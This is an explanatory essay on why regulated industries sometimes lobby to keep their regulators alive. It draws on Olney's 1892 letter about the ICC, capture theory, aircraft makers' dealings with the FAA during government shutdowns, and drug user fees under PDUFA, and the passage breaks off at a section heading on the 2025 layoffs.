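# Why regulated firms sometimes lobby to keep their own overseers alive

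## The puzzle of a firm defending its own regulator

Regulated firms usually want fewer rules and smaller fines from the public bodies that supervise them. But sometimes an industry lobbies to keep its supervisor alive. In the United States, aircraft makers have defended the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Drug developers have defended the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and chemical makers have defended the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents at their plants. Developers of advanced AI now make their own requests about the federal government's AI testing center. Scholars have argued since the 1950s about what such support means, and much of the argument goes back to one letter by a railroad lawyer.

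### A railroad lawyer's advice

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887, after farmers and shippers complained of exorbitant and discriminatory railroad rates. On December 28, 1892, Richard Olney, a Boston corporate attorney who would become US attorney general the following March, wrote about it to Charles E. Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad. He advised Perkins "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." Olney wrote that it "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal" because the courts had cut back the Commission's functions. He expected the Commission to lean further toward the railroads' view as it aged, and to shield them from hostile laws passed in haste (letter printed in Carpenter and Moss, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, 2014).

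In an earlier passage of the letter that gets less attention, Olney warned Perkins that an attempt to abolish the Commission would probably fail. If the railroads had argued that the Commission was useless, Congress would very probably respond by giving it the power it lacked. Olney's first reason for opposing abolition was therefore that an attack would backfire, not that the commissioners would be friendly. The New York Review of Books printed the passage in June 1973, in an essay that misdates the letter to 1894 and differs from the usual text in a few words.

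Many writers have since cited the letter as proof that industry controlled American regulation from the start. Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only that one possibly self-interested observer predicted such control. The objection seems right, and the later record strengthens it. In *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), the political scientist Samuel Huntington found that railroads mostly opposed the Commission until the First World War and became its main supporters only afterwards. By then, on his account, the Commission had stamped out the worst discriminatory practices and the companies had decided to live with it. The railroads came to support a strong commission, whereas Olney had recommended keeping a weak one.

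Historians also disagree about whether the railroads ever wanted regulation. Gabriel Kolko argued in the 1960s that they did, to escape rate wars. Robert Bradley and Roger Donway, writing for Econlib in 2015 from a free-market position, reply that much of what Kolko took for enthusiasm was concession under threat. Their best example is the 1885 Senate committee testimony of Charles Francis Adams Jr., president of the Union Pacific, whose last answer looks like a request for a regulator if read alone. Adams began by proposing a commission that could only investigate, report and recommend. When the senators made clear that they would not consider so weak a body, he accepted some minor rules, such as a ban on free passes, and urged them to build up the commission's powers slowly.

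Other historians had reached a similar view earlier. McCraw's *Regulation in America* (1975) reports Lee Benson's conclusion that railroad men supported regulation somewhat reluctantly. The historian Maury Klein was harsher, saying that critics had "pretty thoroughly demolished" Kolko's version of events. He is quoted in Burt's *The Political Capitalism of Gabriel Kolko* (2015), a post by a former railroad executive on an advocacy blog. Klein's judgment may go too far, since even Bradley and Donway credit Kolko with showing that the industrialists of the period were less devoted to free markets than earlier accounts suggested.

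### What a firm might be defending

"Overseer" here means any public body that licenses, inspects, tests, investigates or sets standards for an industry, whether or not it can punish. A firm's stake in an overseer depends heavily on what the body does. A licensing regulator, such as the FAA or the FDA, must give its approval before a firm may sell or operate. An investigation board, such as the Chemical Safety Board, finds the causes of accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or forbid anything. A standards body develops measurements, tests and guidelines, which are often voluntary. The AI testing center in the Commerce Department, called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since fall 2026, is mainly a standards body.

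Overseers also face different kinds of threats. The plainest is abolition, which normally takes a new statute if Congress created the body by statute. Cutting off its funding is easier. Congress establishes an agency's legal basis through an authorization and funds it each year through an appropriation, so an agency can lose its funding while remaining authorized. An agency can also lose staff even when its funding does not fall. According to figures Huntington collected, the ICC's appropriation rose from about $10.5 million in fiscal 1947 to $11.4 million in fiscal 1950, while its average workforce fell from about 2,280 to 2,160.

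A company waiting for a license may care more about whether the agency has someone to review its application than about the agency's total budget. An agency that keeps all its legal powers but has nobody to approve licenses is worse for that company than one with modest powers and enough staff. A company under investigation might welcome a staff shortage.

A firm can also defend a regulator's existence without defending its powers. Olney wanted the Commission to survive because it could do so little. A trade association can likewise ask Congress to fund an agency in the spring and fight a new enforcement power in the fall without contradicting itself. "The industry supports its regulator" is therefore ambiguous, because a firm may want a regulator that can refuse its requests or one with a respectable name but little power.

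### Three accounts of regulation

According to the public-interest account, governments regulate to correct market failures, where private trade left alone serves people badly. Patients cannot judge for themselves whether a new drug is safe, so an agency checks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, describe how the economist George Stigler attacked this account in 1971, claiming that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. If Stigler was right, a firm that defends its regulator is no puzzle. But the public-interest account is also consistent with such a firm, since honest sellers also gain when buyers have reason to trust what is on sale.

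What Olney predicted is usually called capture, the steering of a regulator toward the interests of the industry it regulates and away from the public's. Carpenter and Moss add the strict condition that the industry must bring this about by its own intent and action. An industry can also benefit from regulation by coincidence, through a regulator's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also serves the industry. Few accusations of capture meet their standard, which requires the accuser to offer a contestable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry worked for the change effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

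Regulatory capture can be strong or weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new agency. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public still benefits overall. This distinction matters when interpreting a firm's support for its regulator, because the firm may be defending a weakly captured agency that the public also has good reason to keep. The historian William Novak argues in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture* (2014) that capture theory relies on a short and increasingly outdated account of American regulation, and that reformers understood how private interests corrupt public bodies before the theory was invented.

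The third account comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who named it "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. His example was the laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such a law on moral grounds, which gives politicians an argument they can repeat in public. Bootleggers support it because they can sell more illegal liquor when the legal stores are closed. Yandle had two separate groups in mind, but a single company can have both kinds of motive. An aircraft maker, for example, doesn't want its planes to crash and also wants them certified on time.

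### Reading requests instead of reasons

A firm's own explanation of its support is poor evidence, because firms write much the same public letter whatever their motive. A company that wants quicker approvals, one that hopes new rules will burden its rivals, and one whose engineers fear an accident all write that the agency needs resources to protect the public. No firm tells a congressional committee that it supports an agency because the supervision is nominal, though Olney gave that reason in private correspondence.

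Even candid testimony, quoted without its context, can fit two different motives. In June 1911, shortly after the Supreme Court ruled against Standard Oil in an antitrust case, Elbert Gary, the chairman of U.S. Steel, told a House committee that he would welcome a government authority that would review his company's costs and tell it what prices it had the right to charge. Kolko took this as a request for price controls that would end competition in steel. Bradley and Donway, in their Econlib essay, point out that federal investigators had been examining U.S. Steel for six years, and they think Gary wanted relief from antitrust rules that nobody could interpret. The testimony fits their reading better, since Gary also said his company had already made prices reasonably stable.

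A firm's silence about a rule is also hard to interpret. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He presumed that the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule can also go unopposed because of inertia, the many obstacles to changing American law, or public support for the rule. They cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation moves income around, so an investigator who looks for winners will always find some.

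A firm's requests are better evidence of its motives, because they are specific and different motives should lead to different requests. A firm might ask for delegation, in which the regulator authorizes the firm's own employees to carry out approvals on the regulator's behalf. It might ask for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter and can block some lawsuits brought under state law. Or it might ask for an entry barrier, which is a cost or rule that falls more heavily on new competitors than on established firms.

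| Motive | What the firm should ask for | What would count against the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Needing approval in order to sell | An approving office that stays open; delegation of routine work | Indifference to whether the office can function |
| Speed | More reviewers and firm deadlines | Support for the agency with no interest in review times |
| Public trust | An overseer able to refuse, and seen to do so | Opposition to any power of refusal |
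| A shield from lawsuits and state rules | Preemption | Willingness to leave state law in force |
| Keeping competitors out | Entry rules that burden newcomers | Support for exemptions that help small rivals |
| Safety | Duties that impose costs on the firm itself | Support that ends when the costs arrive |

The table's rows overlap, since a firm that cannot sell without approval will also want reviewers. A firm may also hold several motives at once, so the table can suggest which explanation is more likely but can't rule out the others. Adams's testimony is another reason for caution, because by the end of his hearing he was asking for what he thought he could get. A request is better evidence of a firm's motives if it was made before the firm was under threat, or if granting it would leave the firm worse off in some way.

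A case in the 1973 essay in The New York Review of Books shows how the test works. In 1967 reporters and a few members of Congress publicized filthy conditions in meat plants, and the head of the American Meat Institute, the packers' trade association, worried that people would eat less meat. He persuaded the two largest packers, Swift and Armour, to back a compromise bill for federal action against bad state-inspected plants. The packers seem to have been trying to win public trust, but according to the essay, the Agriculture Department then declined to make the state agencies meet federal standards or to take over from them, and the press lost interest. A firm that wanted trust backed by real inspection should have minded that. If the packers only wanted the bad publicity to stop, a law without enforcement served them just as well.

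### The fallback

Whether a firm will defend its overseer depends on its motives and on what it thinks would govern it if the overseer disappeared: the courts, the states, foreign agencies, a sudden political decision, or nothing. The firm should compare the overseer with this fallback. A railroad president in 1892 would naturally have wanted the ICC gone if he compared it with complete freedom, but Olney advised comparing it with the fallback instead.

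Olney's reasoning can be expressed as a comparison of expected gain and loss. Suppose an attempt to abolish the Commission has a chance *q* of success. If it succeeds, the railroads gain *G*; if it fails, Congress strengthens the Commission and they lose *L*. The attempt is worthwhile only if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*. With a one-in-five chance of success, the gain from abolition would have to be more than four times the loss from a stronger Commission. Olney thought success unlikely, and the gain could not have been large because the supervision was already nominal. Even success might not have freed the railroads, because an angry public could still have pressed Congress for something harsher.

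Going without regulation had just proved a short-lived option for the railroads. Huntington recounts that Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, after the Supreme Court struck down the states' attempts to control railroad abuses. The Court had ruled only months earlier, in 1886.

A large company may prefer a federal regulator because the alternative is regulation by the states. Bradley and Donway hold that once railroads crossed the continent, their owners preferred consistent national rules, even if those rules were stricter. The New York Review essay gives a less flattering explanation for why Gary and John D. Rockefeller favored federal licensing of corporations around the turn of the century: they expected to get their way more cheaply with Congress and one federal bureaucracy than with forty-eight state legislatures.

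A firm can therefore switch from opposing its regulator to defending it, with the same motives, when the alternative to that regulator changes. A firm has the most reason to defend its regulator when the law requires an approval that only one office can give. If Congress closed that office but kept the requirement, the firm could not legally sell its finished product.

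## When a firm cannot sell without the regulator's signature: aircraft certification

Aircraft manufacturing depends more plainly on its regulator operating than any other industry in this survey does. A company that wants to sell a new airplane in the United States needs FAA approval for the design, the factory and every aircraft built there. Each aircraft must also be on the FAA's register. If any of these is missing, nobody may use the aircraft commercially.

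### The approvals a new aircraft needs

| Approval | What it covers | What cannot happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design, including all component parts | Production for sale |
| Production certificate | The factory, its staff and its quality controls | Routine production later than six months after the type certificate |
| Registration | The ownership of one aircraft | Delivery to a buyer, export or import |
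| Airworthiness certificate | The condition of one finished aircraft | Flight in air commerce |

The type certificate takes the longest. The Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* (2026) gives a range of five to nine years for a new type. An application for an airliner is valid for only five years, so a developer may need an extension.

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases, and the agency has tasks in each. Early on, it settles the "certification basis", the rules that the particular design must meet. It then reviews the company's plan for showing compliance, inspects the prototypes, authorizes the official flight tests and convenes a final board. The company's engineers can do a lot of work between these steps without the FAA, but until the agency settles the certification basis, they have to guess which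 rules they are designing for.

A company with a type certificate but no production certificate may build aircraft of that design for up to six months. During that period, the FAA has to inspect every aircraft itself. The FAA's *Production Certificates*, a guidance page for applicants, warns that limited resources may delay those inspections. Once the company holds a production certificate, it can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft without further proof.

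The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification Process* lists registration before the airworthiness certificate. The U.S. Code forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate, and under another section of the U.S. Code (2011) an owner who knowingly flies an unregistered aircraft commits an offense. A closed registry therefore blocks a finished aircraft just when the customer is due to take it and pay, whereas a seven-year design project can absorb two lost weeks.

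Some manufacturers are more exposed than others to an empty FAA office. The FAA lets staff at some established companies issue airworthiness certificates, although only the agency itself can issue an original type certificate. Boeing regained the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 jets in July 2026 (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). According to the Congressional Research Service, none of the companies developing electric air taxis has a delegation arrangement for its own staff. These newcomers therefore depend more than Boeing does on the FAA's own employees, and should be even keener to keep the agency fully staffed.

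### An industry that asked for the requirement

None of these federal approvals existed before the Air Commerce Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on May 20, 1926. People in the aviation business had lobbied for such approvals. An FAA history of the agency's origins attributes the law to industry leaders who believed that the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a short biography of the law's main architect, gives more weight to safety. Many people feared chaos from unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots, and those with commercial interests in air transportation pushed the government to set safety standards.

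The two histories establish that commercial operators wanted a federal safety regulator before any law required them to have one. Together they make it plausible that fear of crashes was keeping customers away, but neither offers evidence of lost passengers or canceled orders, and both come from the agency whose founding they celebrate.

On December 7, 1926, the Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch made its first official airworthiness inspection. Its inspector, Ralph Lockwood, tried out a Stinson Detroiter that Canadian Air Express was about to receive. The branch's first regulations followed on December 31, with a $500 fine for failing to apply for the required licenses. On March 29, 1927, the branch issued Type Certificate No. 1 for the Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane.

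This history limits what the need for approval can explain. A manufacturer in 1925 did not need a federal signature in order to sell, so that need cannot have been its reason for asking Congress to create one. The motive applies only after the requirement exists. From then on, even a company that would have preferred no regulation has a reason to keep the office staffed. (Economic regulation of the airlines was a separate matter, later in the hands of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set routes and fares.)

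### Three shutdowns

If Congress fails to pass an appropriation, much of the federal government shuts down. Agencies must send employees home unless their work is needed to protect life and property or is otherwise required by law. Aircraft makers still legally need approval, but many of the people who can grant it are absent. Shutdowns are therefore short natural experiments, though most of the figures on their effects come from the affected companies.

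The 16-day government shutdown that began on October 1, 2013, closed the FAA's Aircraft Registry. On October 7 the agency decided to recall about 800 furloughed employees to work on urgent safety orders and on oversight of airlines, repair stations and factories. Registry staff were not among them. General Aviation News' *Government shutdown stops aircraft sales* (2013) reported that virtually all aircraft sales had stopped, because every sale, export or import needed a certificate of registration.

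The manufacturers' response fits the motive closely. AviationPros' *FAA Registry Office Remains Closed Despite Recall of 800 Employees* reports that Pete Bunce, the president of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), asked the FAA to extend the recall to the registry so that companies could deliver their aircraft. The safety inspectors were already coming back, but the manufacturers still lacked the people who process registrations.

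Bunce also described the registry's work as supporting safety and security. Six general aviation associations repeated the argument when a brief shutdown closed the office again in January 2018. They wrote to the transportation secretary that the registry was "vital to protection of human life and property", according to the National Business Aviation Association's *General Aviation Groups Urge DOT to Reopen Aircraft Registry for Essential Functions* (2018). The claim had some basis, since police and security agencies use registration data. But the associations also had to make it, because the law lets an office stay open in a shutdown only for purposes of that kind.

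Later that year, Congress gave the associations what they wanted in Section 518 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which directs the agency to keep the registry open during a lapse in appropriations (AIN, *FAA Bill Shields Registry from Budget Whims*, 2018). NBAA (2019) confirms that it and other aviation groups had lobbied for the clause, which protects the single office whose closure stopped deliveries. Because the government was open when the law passed, this request is better evidence than the pleas made during a shutdown.

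The next long shutdown began in December 2018 and lasted 35 days. The registry stayed open, but on January 10, 2019, 34 aviation associations and unions complained to President Trump and the leaders of Congress that the FAA had classed the registry's lawyers as non-essential, so nobody was processing non-routine registrations. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association published their letter (AOPA, 2019). Most of the staff who certify aircraft were on furlough. The FAA and its foreign counterparts could not finish approving each other's aircraft, and new planes already delivered to airlines sat idle because no inspector could authorize their operation.

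This last complaint concerns a further approval that the airline needs, rather than the manufacturer. *Government Shutdown Has ‘Inflicted Real Damage’ to U.S. Aviation System* (2019), a Bloomberg report in Fortune, describes Delta Air Lines waiting for FAA inspectors to clear its first Airbus A220s. A union official said that NetJets, which operates corporate jets, could not add aircraft to its charter fleet. Yet Airbus told Bloomberg that it saw no significant slowdown in its deliveries, and Delta expected no disruption to its schedules. The article notes that manufacturers like Airbus often have employees authorized to give some FAA approvals, which probably explains part of the difference.

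The letter is weaker evidence about manufacturers than its long list of signatures suggests. The signatories included unions of pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers, and much of the text concerns unpaid federal workers and airport security lines. A manufacturer and a controllers' union can both want the FAA open for very different reasons. According to an FAA statement, the agency amended its shutdown plan on January 14 and began to recall more employees. It had already started bringing back some inspectors, so the letter may have made no difference.

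After the shutdown, the industry moved from protecting one FAA office to protecting the whole agency. NBAA (2019) supported a bill that would let the FAA keep operating on money from the Airport and Airway Trust Fund, which aviation users pay into.

The fullest account of what manufacturers lose comes from the six-week shutdown that began on October 1, 2025. James Viola, a former FAA employee who had become GAMA's president, told a Senate subcommittee on November 18 that the worst effect on manufacturers was a complete stop to new certification projects (*Testimony of James A. Viola*, 2025). He said the agency could not accept any new application for a design or production approval. The backlog included small jobs, such as modified seating or different equipment, that repair stations in nearly every state do for customers.

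Existing projects fared better. Viola said this was largely because delegation let companies continue much of their development and manufacturing with their own authorized staff. But the FAA could not fully keep up its oversight of those staff or its appointment of new ones, and some flight tests needed specialist FAA pilots who could not travel.

According to Viola, the FAA's safety organization was hiring about 600 engineers, pilots, inspectors and technical specialists when the shutdown started, and they were left waiting. A new certification engineer needs six to twelve months of training to become productive, and a flight test pilot takes several years to qualify, so Viola called the shutdown a "multi-year set back" in some specialties. His forecast had partly come true by December, when GAMA (2025) told House leaders that some newly hired employees had left the agency.

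Some of his requests concerned details of FAA staffing that a trade association would have little reason to raise if it wanted a weak regulator. He asked Congress to extend the FAA's power to hire specialists directly, because private companies hire in days while the ordinary federal process can take months. He also asked the administration to let federal employees carry unused vacation into 2026, because they would otherwise have to use it by January 10 or lose it, just when manufacturers needed them to clear the backlog.

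None of the three episodes can show what manufacturers would do if Congress offered to abolish both the certification requirement and the staff, because a shutdown removes only the staff.

### What a week of delay costs

In October 2013, GAMA forecast that the closed registry would delay more than 150 new aircraft worth over $1.9 billion by the middle of the month (AviationPros, *GAMA Joins Other Aviation Associations To Call For End To U.S. Government*). An earlier letter had put the number at up to 130 aircraft worth $1.5 billion (AOPA, *Aircraft registry, knowledge tests snarled by shutdown*). The White House budget office later cited 156 deliveries worth $1.9 billion in *Impacts and Costs of the October 2013 Federal Government Shutdown* (2013), but it took the figure from GAMA, and there seems to be no independent count.

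The $1.9 billion is also the value of the aircraft, not the loss to their makers, who still owned them and could deliver them once the registry reopened. A rough estimate of the loss starts from the cost of having money tied up in an unsold product. Suppose a company could otherwise earn, or must pay its lenders, 8% a year:

$1.9 billion × 0.08 ÷ 52 ≈ $2.9 million a week

For an aircraft worth about $12 million, the average here, the financing cost is close to $19,000 per week. If all 156 aircraft had been ready on the first day and waited all 16 days, the total would have been about $6.7 million. They became ready gradually, so the actual total may be closer to half that. The headline number is therefore hundreds of times larger than the financing cost.

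The calculation leaves out canceled orders, storage, idle workers and penalties for late delivery. It also treats large and small companies alike, though a small manufacturer that needs this month's deliveries to pay this month's wages could be in serious difficulty long before the interest mattered. Still, a few million dollars is modest for an industry of this size. It was enough to justify lobbying for one clause in a long bill, which costs little, but it would not by itself explain a decade of campaigning for stable FAA funding.

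Delay at the design stage costs much more. A manufacturer with $1 billion invested in an uncertified design loses $80 million a year at the same 8%. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing's 737 MAX 7 was certified in August 2026 after more than eight years, and that the larger 777X is more than five years behind its original schedule. Investors take such delays seriously. On September 28, 2026, the FAA announced that it would not certify the 737 MAX 10 until Boeing resolved a newly disclosed software problem, and Boeing's shares closed down 6.9% (The Straits Times, *US aviation authority delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software issue*, 2026).

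These delays had many causes besides a shortage of FAA staff, and more reviewers would not have fixed the MAX 10's software. But they show why a manufacturer might care far more about the FAA's capacity to handle new designs than about two weeks without a registry. They also help explain Viola's concern about the 600 recruits, since an engineer the FAA fails to hire this year is missing from reviews for several years.

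### The certificate as an export asset

Abolishing both the FAA and the approval requirement would let a manufacturer sell aircraft at home without certification. But every importing country has its own airworthiness standards, so the manufacturer would have to rely on foreign agencies to approve its exports.

American manufacturers now avoid most of that burden through mutual recognition, under which each country's authority relies on the other's findings. *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes this arrangement between the United States and the European Union. Under an agreement signed in 2008, the FAA leads certification of aircraft designed in the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then "validates" the result, checking the aircraft against European standards without repeating all the work. For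 an Airbus, the agencies swap roles. Officials at both told the auditors that the system shortens approvals and makes it easier for manufacturers to sell abroad.

EASA can accept an FAA finding because it trusts that competent people reached it by a sound method. If it lost that trust, it could examine more of each American design itself, and the manufacturer would wait longer and pay for much of the work twice. Slower validation would put part of America's aviation exports at risk. GAO cites an industry figure of $126.5 billion for those exports in 2019, which covers aviation products of every kind.

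Viola made the same connection in 2025, saying that the shutdown had made the United States "appear unreliable as a certifying authority" and that FAA staff had missed international meetings, which left room for other countries to shape global rules. The 2019 letter raised a more immediate worry. Some repair stations need certificates that expire unless the FAA inspects the stations periodically, and the signatories expected those businesses to lose contracts to foreign competitors whose governments were still renewing certificates.

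This gives exporters a reason to want a regulator that does its job well, not just one that stays open. EASA, the European regulator, would give little weight to a certificate from an agency known to approve everything. The two deadly crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, raised doubts about how rigorously the agency reviewed aircraft.

This incentive is weakened, though, because all American manufacturers share the FAA's reputation, while an easy approval benefits only the company that receives it. Each company would like the agency to be strict in general but lenient with that company. GAMA, which represents more than 140 companies, has more reason to protect the shared reputation than any single member does.

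Foreign acceptance also rewards the FAA only for being strict enough to satisfy EASA and the other authorities. If American and European regulators relaxed a standard together, exporters would lose nothing. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two agencies are trying to simplify approvals jointly, at least for new kinds of aircraft. That may be sensible, since GAO could not tell whether the existing differences between the two systems appreciably affect safety.

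### The British test

Britain's departure from the European Union tested the same motive under different conditions. After the 2016 referendum, British aerospace, medicines and chemicals companies faced the prospect of British authorities taking over their regulation from EASA, the European Medicines Agency and the European Chemicals Agency. If the companies mainly wanted a regulator they could influence, a smaller national one should have appealed to them.

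Their main trade bodies argued for staying in the European systems or as close to them as possible. Prime Minister Theresa May took up the idea in her Mansion House speech of March 2, 2018, proposing to explore associate membership of the three agencies. She accepted that Britain would have to abide by their rules and contribute to their costs. The first advantage she gave was that products would need only one series of approvals, in one country.

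The request failed. The trade agreement of December 2020 left Britain outside all three agencies, and at the start of 2021 the Civil Aviation Authority took over the certification of British aircraft designs. Britain also opened its own chemicals register, UK REACH. Companies that had already registered substances with the European agency would have to submit safety data again, and in many cases buy the right to use data they shared with other firms. Industry put the cost at about £1 billion, and the government's later central estimate was about £2 billion. Ministers have postponed the data deadlines, and in 2025 they consulted on postponing them again, to 2029 and later.

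A further agreement between Britain and the EU in November 2026 reduces some duplicate checks, but only in other industries. *UK-EU deal* (Bale, 2026) lists food exports, carbon trading and youth mobility as the areas expected to help the British economy.

The British industries were willing to accept rules over which their own government would have had little say, as long as one approval remained valid across the continent. This is much easier to explain if they wanted the approval that the most customers accept than if they simply wanted a friendly regulator at home. But these companies had already paid to comply with the European system, so they might have resisted any change that made them pay again, whichever regulator was stricter.

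### Capacity and speed, but not strictness

A firm that needs approval to sell is likely to defend the regulator's staff, funding and ability to decide quickly. It doesn't have the same reason to defend difficult tests. Viola's requests to the Senate fit this prediction. He asked for a full-year appropriation, protection from shutdowns, faster hiring and flexible vacation rules, none of which would make approval harder to obtain.

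Manufacturers sometimes ask for more rules, and they may do so to speed up certification. Viola complained that the FAA was slow to issue regulations and technical standards for new technology. When no general rule fits a new feature, the agency and the company have to negotiate special conditions or an exemption for that one design, which takes time and makes the outcome harder to predict. In June 2026 the FAA proposed writing its most frequently granted exemptions and special conditions into the regulations for large aircraft. It expects the change to reduce costs and delays.

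One of the stalled rules Viola mentioned fits less well, because it concerned the disclosure of safety-critical information and would presumably impose duties on manufacturers themselves. But he mentioned it only in a list of work that the shutdown had interrupted.

Pressure for speed also comes from government. On September 30, 2026, two days after the FAA's announcement about the MAX 10, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked whether the agency could move faster while keeping aviation safe, and warned that the United States could fall behind China. A manufacturer could agree with all of this and still sincerely defend the FAA. For a company that needs the agency's signature, asking for a faster regulator is nearly the same as asking for a better-funded one, unless the agency can save time by checking less.

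The need for approval also cannot explain support for agencies that don't grant it. The National Transportation Safety Board issues no certificates, so no manufacturer needs its signature to deliver an airplane. Yet in the same testimony, Viola praised the board for continuing to investigate accidents throughout the 2025 shutdown. During the 2018–19 shutdown, he said, it did only limited work and then spent years recovering from the backlog.

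## When industry pays for its own reviewers: drug user fees

Aircraft manufacturers ask Congress to pay for more FAA staff. Drug companies went further in 1992 and agreed to pay for much of the FDA's reviewing staff themselves, through charges called user fees. Like Boeing, drug companies need their regulator's approval before they can sell a product, and they have put a clearer price on faster reviews than any other industry in this survey.

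### The bargain of 1992

The law required the FDA to review most new drug applications within 180 days, but its reviews took much longer. *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), a history by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the biotech industry's trade group, gives a median review time of 29 months in the late 1980s. Other estimates range from about 20 to 33 months, probably because they cover different drugs and some are medians while others are averages. Companies were selling more than 70% of new medicines abroad first.

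Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), drug makers pay fees, the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers, and the agency accepts target dates for its decisions. BIO recalls that the industry came to support the idea on the condition that the fees were reasonable, all the revenue went to improving reviews, and the FDA committed itself to specific targets. A statute helped the companies as well as the agency because it required all of them to pay. If a company had paid for extra reviewers voluntarily, it would have shortened the wait for its competitors too, so each would have preferred to let the others pay.

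The target is now ten months for a standard application and six months for a "priority" one, which is for a drug that promises a significant improvement in treating a serious condition. For most new drugs, this period starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the company waits about twelve months for a standard review and eight for a priority one. The FDA aims to meet the target for 90% of applications, but according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, no law requires it to. The agency can also meet the target by turning the drug down with a "complete response letter", which tells the company what is preventing approval.

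Companies pay an annual fee on each eligible prescription drug already on the market, which brings in about 80% of the revenue, and a fee for each new application, which brings in the other 20%. The collections in the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* work out to about $404,000 per marketed product and $4.3 million per full application.

A $4.3 million fee is cheap if it makes approval much faster. A drug with sales of $500 million a year brings in that amount in about three days, and approval a month earlier would be worth roughly $42 million in sales, though less in profit. Delay also does more harm to a drug company than to an airplane manufacturer, which can usually deliver a grounded jet later. A drug's patent expires on a fixed date, so the company may never recover the months it spent waiting. American law restores some of the patent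 time lost to FDA review, within limits. FDA approval also reassures doctors and can help a company in court, but neither benefit explains why companies would pay to get it sooner.

User fees now pay for most of the FDA's drug review work. In fiscal 2024, fees of all kinds supplied $3.3 billion of the agency's $6.88 billion budget, or 48%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). The share was 69% for the human drugs program, which includes generic drugs. For review work under PDUFA, which mainly covers new drugs and biological medicines, the share was 78%, according to the FDA's financial report. It was about 56% in fiscal 2007, according to an earlier FDA report.

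### Who writes the terms

The FDA's authority to collect the fees lasts five years at a time. Before each renewal, the agency and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter", which lists the review targets the FDA will aim to meet, the meetings and other services it will provide, and the fees that will pay for them. The agency then sends the package to Congress, which has to pass a new law.

Two trade groups speak for the companies: BIO and the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents many of the largest drug makers. They bring company employees with them, and FDA minutes from March 2026 list staff from Amgen, Pfizer, Vertex and Bayer on the industry side. Patient and consumer groups meet the FDA separately and much less often. The FDA's log, *PDUFA VIII*, records dozens of sessions with industry between November 2025 and early January 2026 and three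 with everyone else.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2025) objects that outsiders can't attend the sessions where the FDA and the companies bargain. The complaint has some merit. Outsiders can read the minutes and comment on the draft, but by then the two parties have agreed on a package and neither has much reason to reopen it.

### How a budget cut can stop the fees

Congress wanted the fees to add to public funding, not replace it, so it attached three conditions, known as triggers. If the FDA fails to meet one, it can lose the right to collect or spend the fees.

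| Condition | Floor in fiscal 2025 | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Congress appropriates at least as much for the FDA's salaries and expenses as in 1997, after inflation | $1.59 billion | $3.52 billion |
| Congress specifies the fee amount in an appropriations act | Some specified amount | $1.42 billion |
| The FDA spends at least as much public money on drug review as in 1997, after inflation | $287.6 million | $399.0 million |

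The floors rise with consumer prices. In 1997 the FDA spent $147.96 million of public money on drug review. The price index stood at 158.3 in October 1996 and 307.671 in October 2023, the month that counts for fiscal 2025:

$147.96 million × (307.671 ÷ 158.3) ≈ $287.6 million

The FDA was therefore about $111 million above the floor. Cutting public spending on drug review by slightly more than that would have made about $1.4 billion in fees, roughly twelve times as much, unavailable to the agency. If total appropriations fall below the first floor, the law requires the agency to refund the fees.

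The triggers are set in dollars, though news reports have sometimes described them as minimum staffing levels. Layoffs matter because much of the public money goes on salaries, so dismissing reviewers or support staff paid from appropriations brings spending closer to the floor. Gaffney (2025), in *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs*, an analysis for the research service AgencyIQ, found that similar programs for medical devices and generic drugs were much closer to their floors. In fiscal 2024, public spending on device reviews was only 16% above its floor.

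The triggers can also distort the rest of the agency's work. When the House proposed its fiscal 2026 FDA budget, agency employees worried that keeping enough public money in drug review might require cutting programs that get no fees, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*.

In November 2025, the FDA asked for more flexible triggers in "an uncertain budgetary environment". Industry refused, even though companies would suffer if the fees stopped. According to FDA minutes from December 4, 2025, industry negotiators called the triggers an important protection for public funding and feared that a looser rule would leave companies paying an even greater share. They preferred a rule that could shut off the whole program to one that made it easier for the government to pay less. This hard bargaining position makes sense if they thought Congress would never let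 the program shut down.

### The layoffs of 2025

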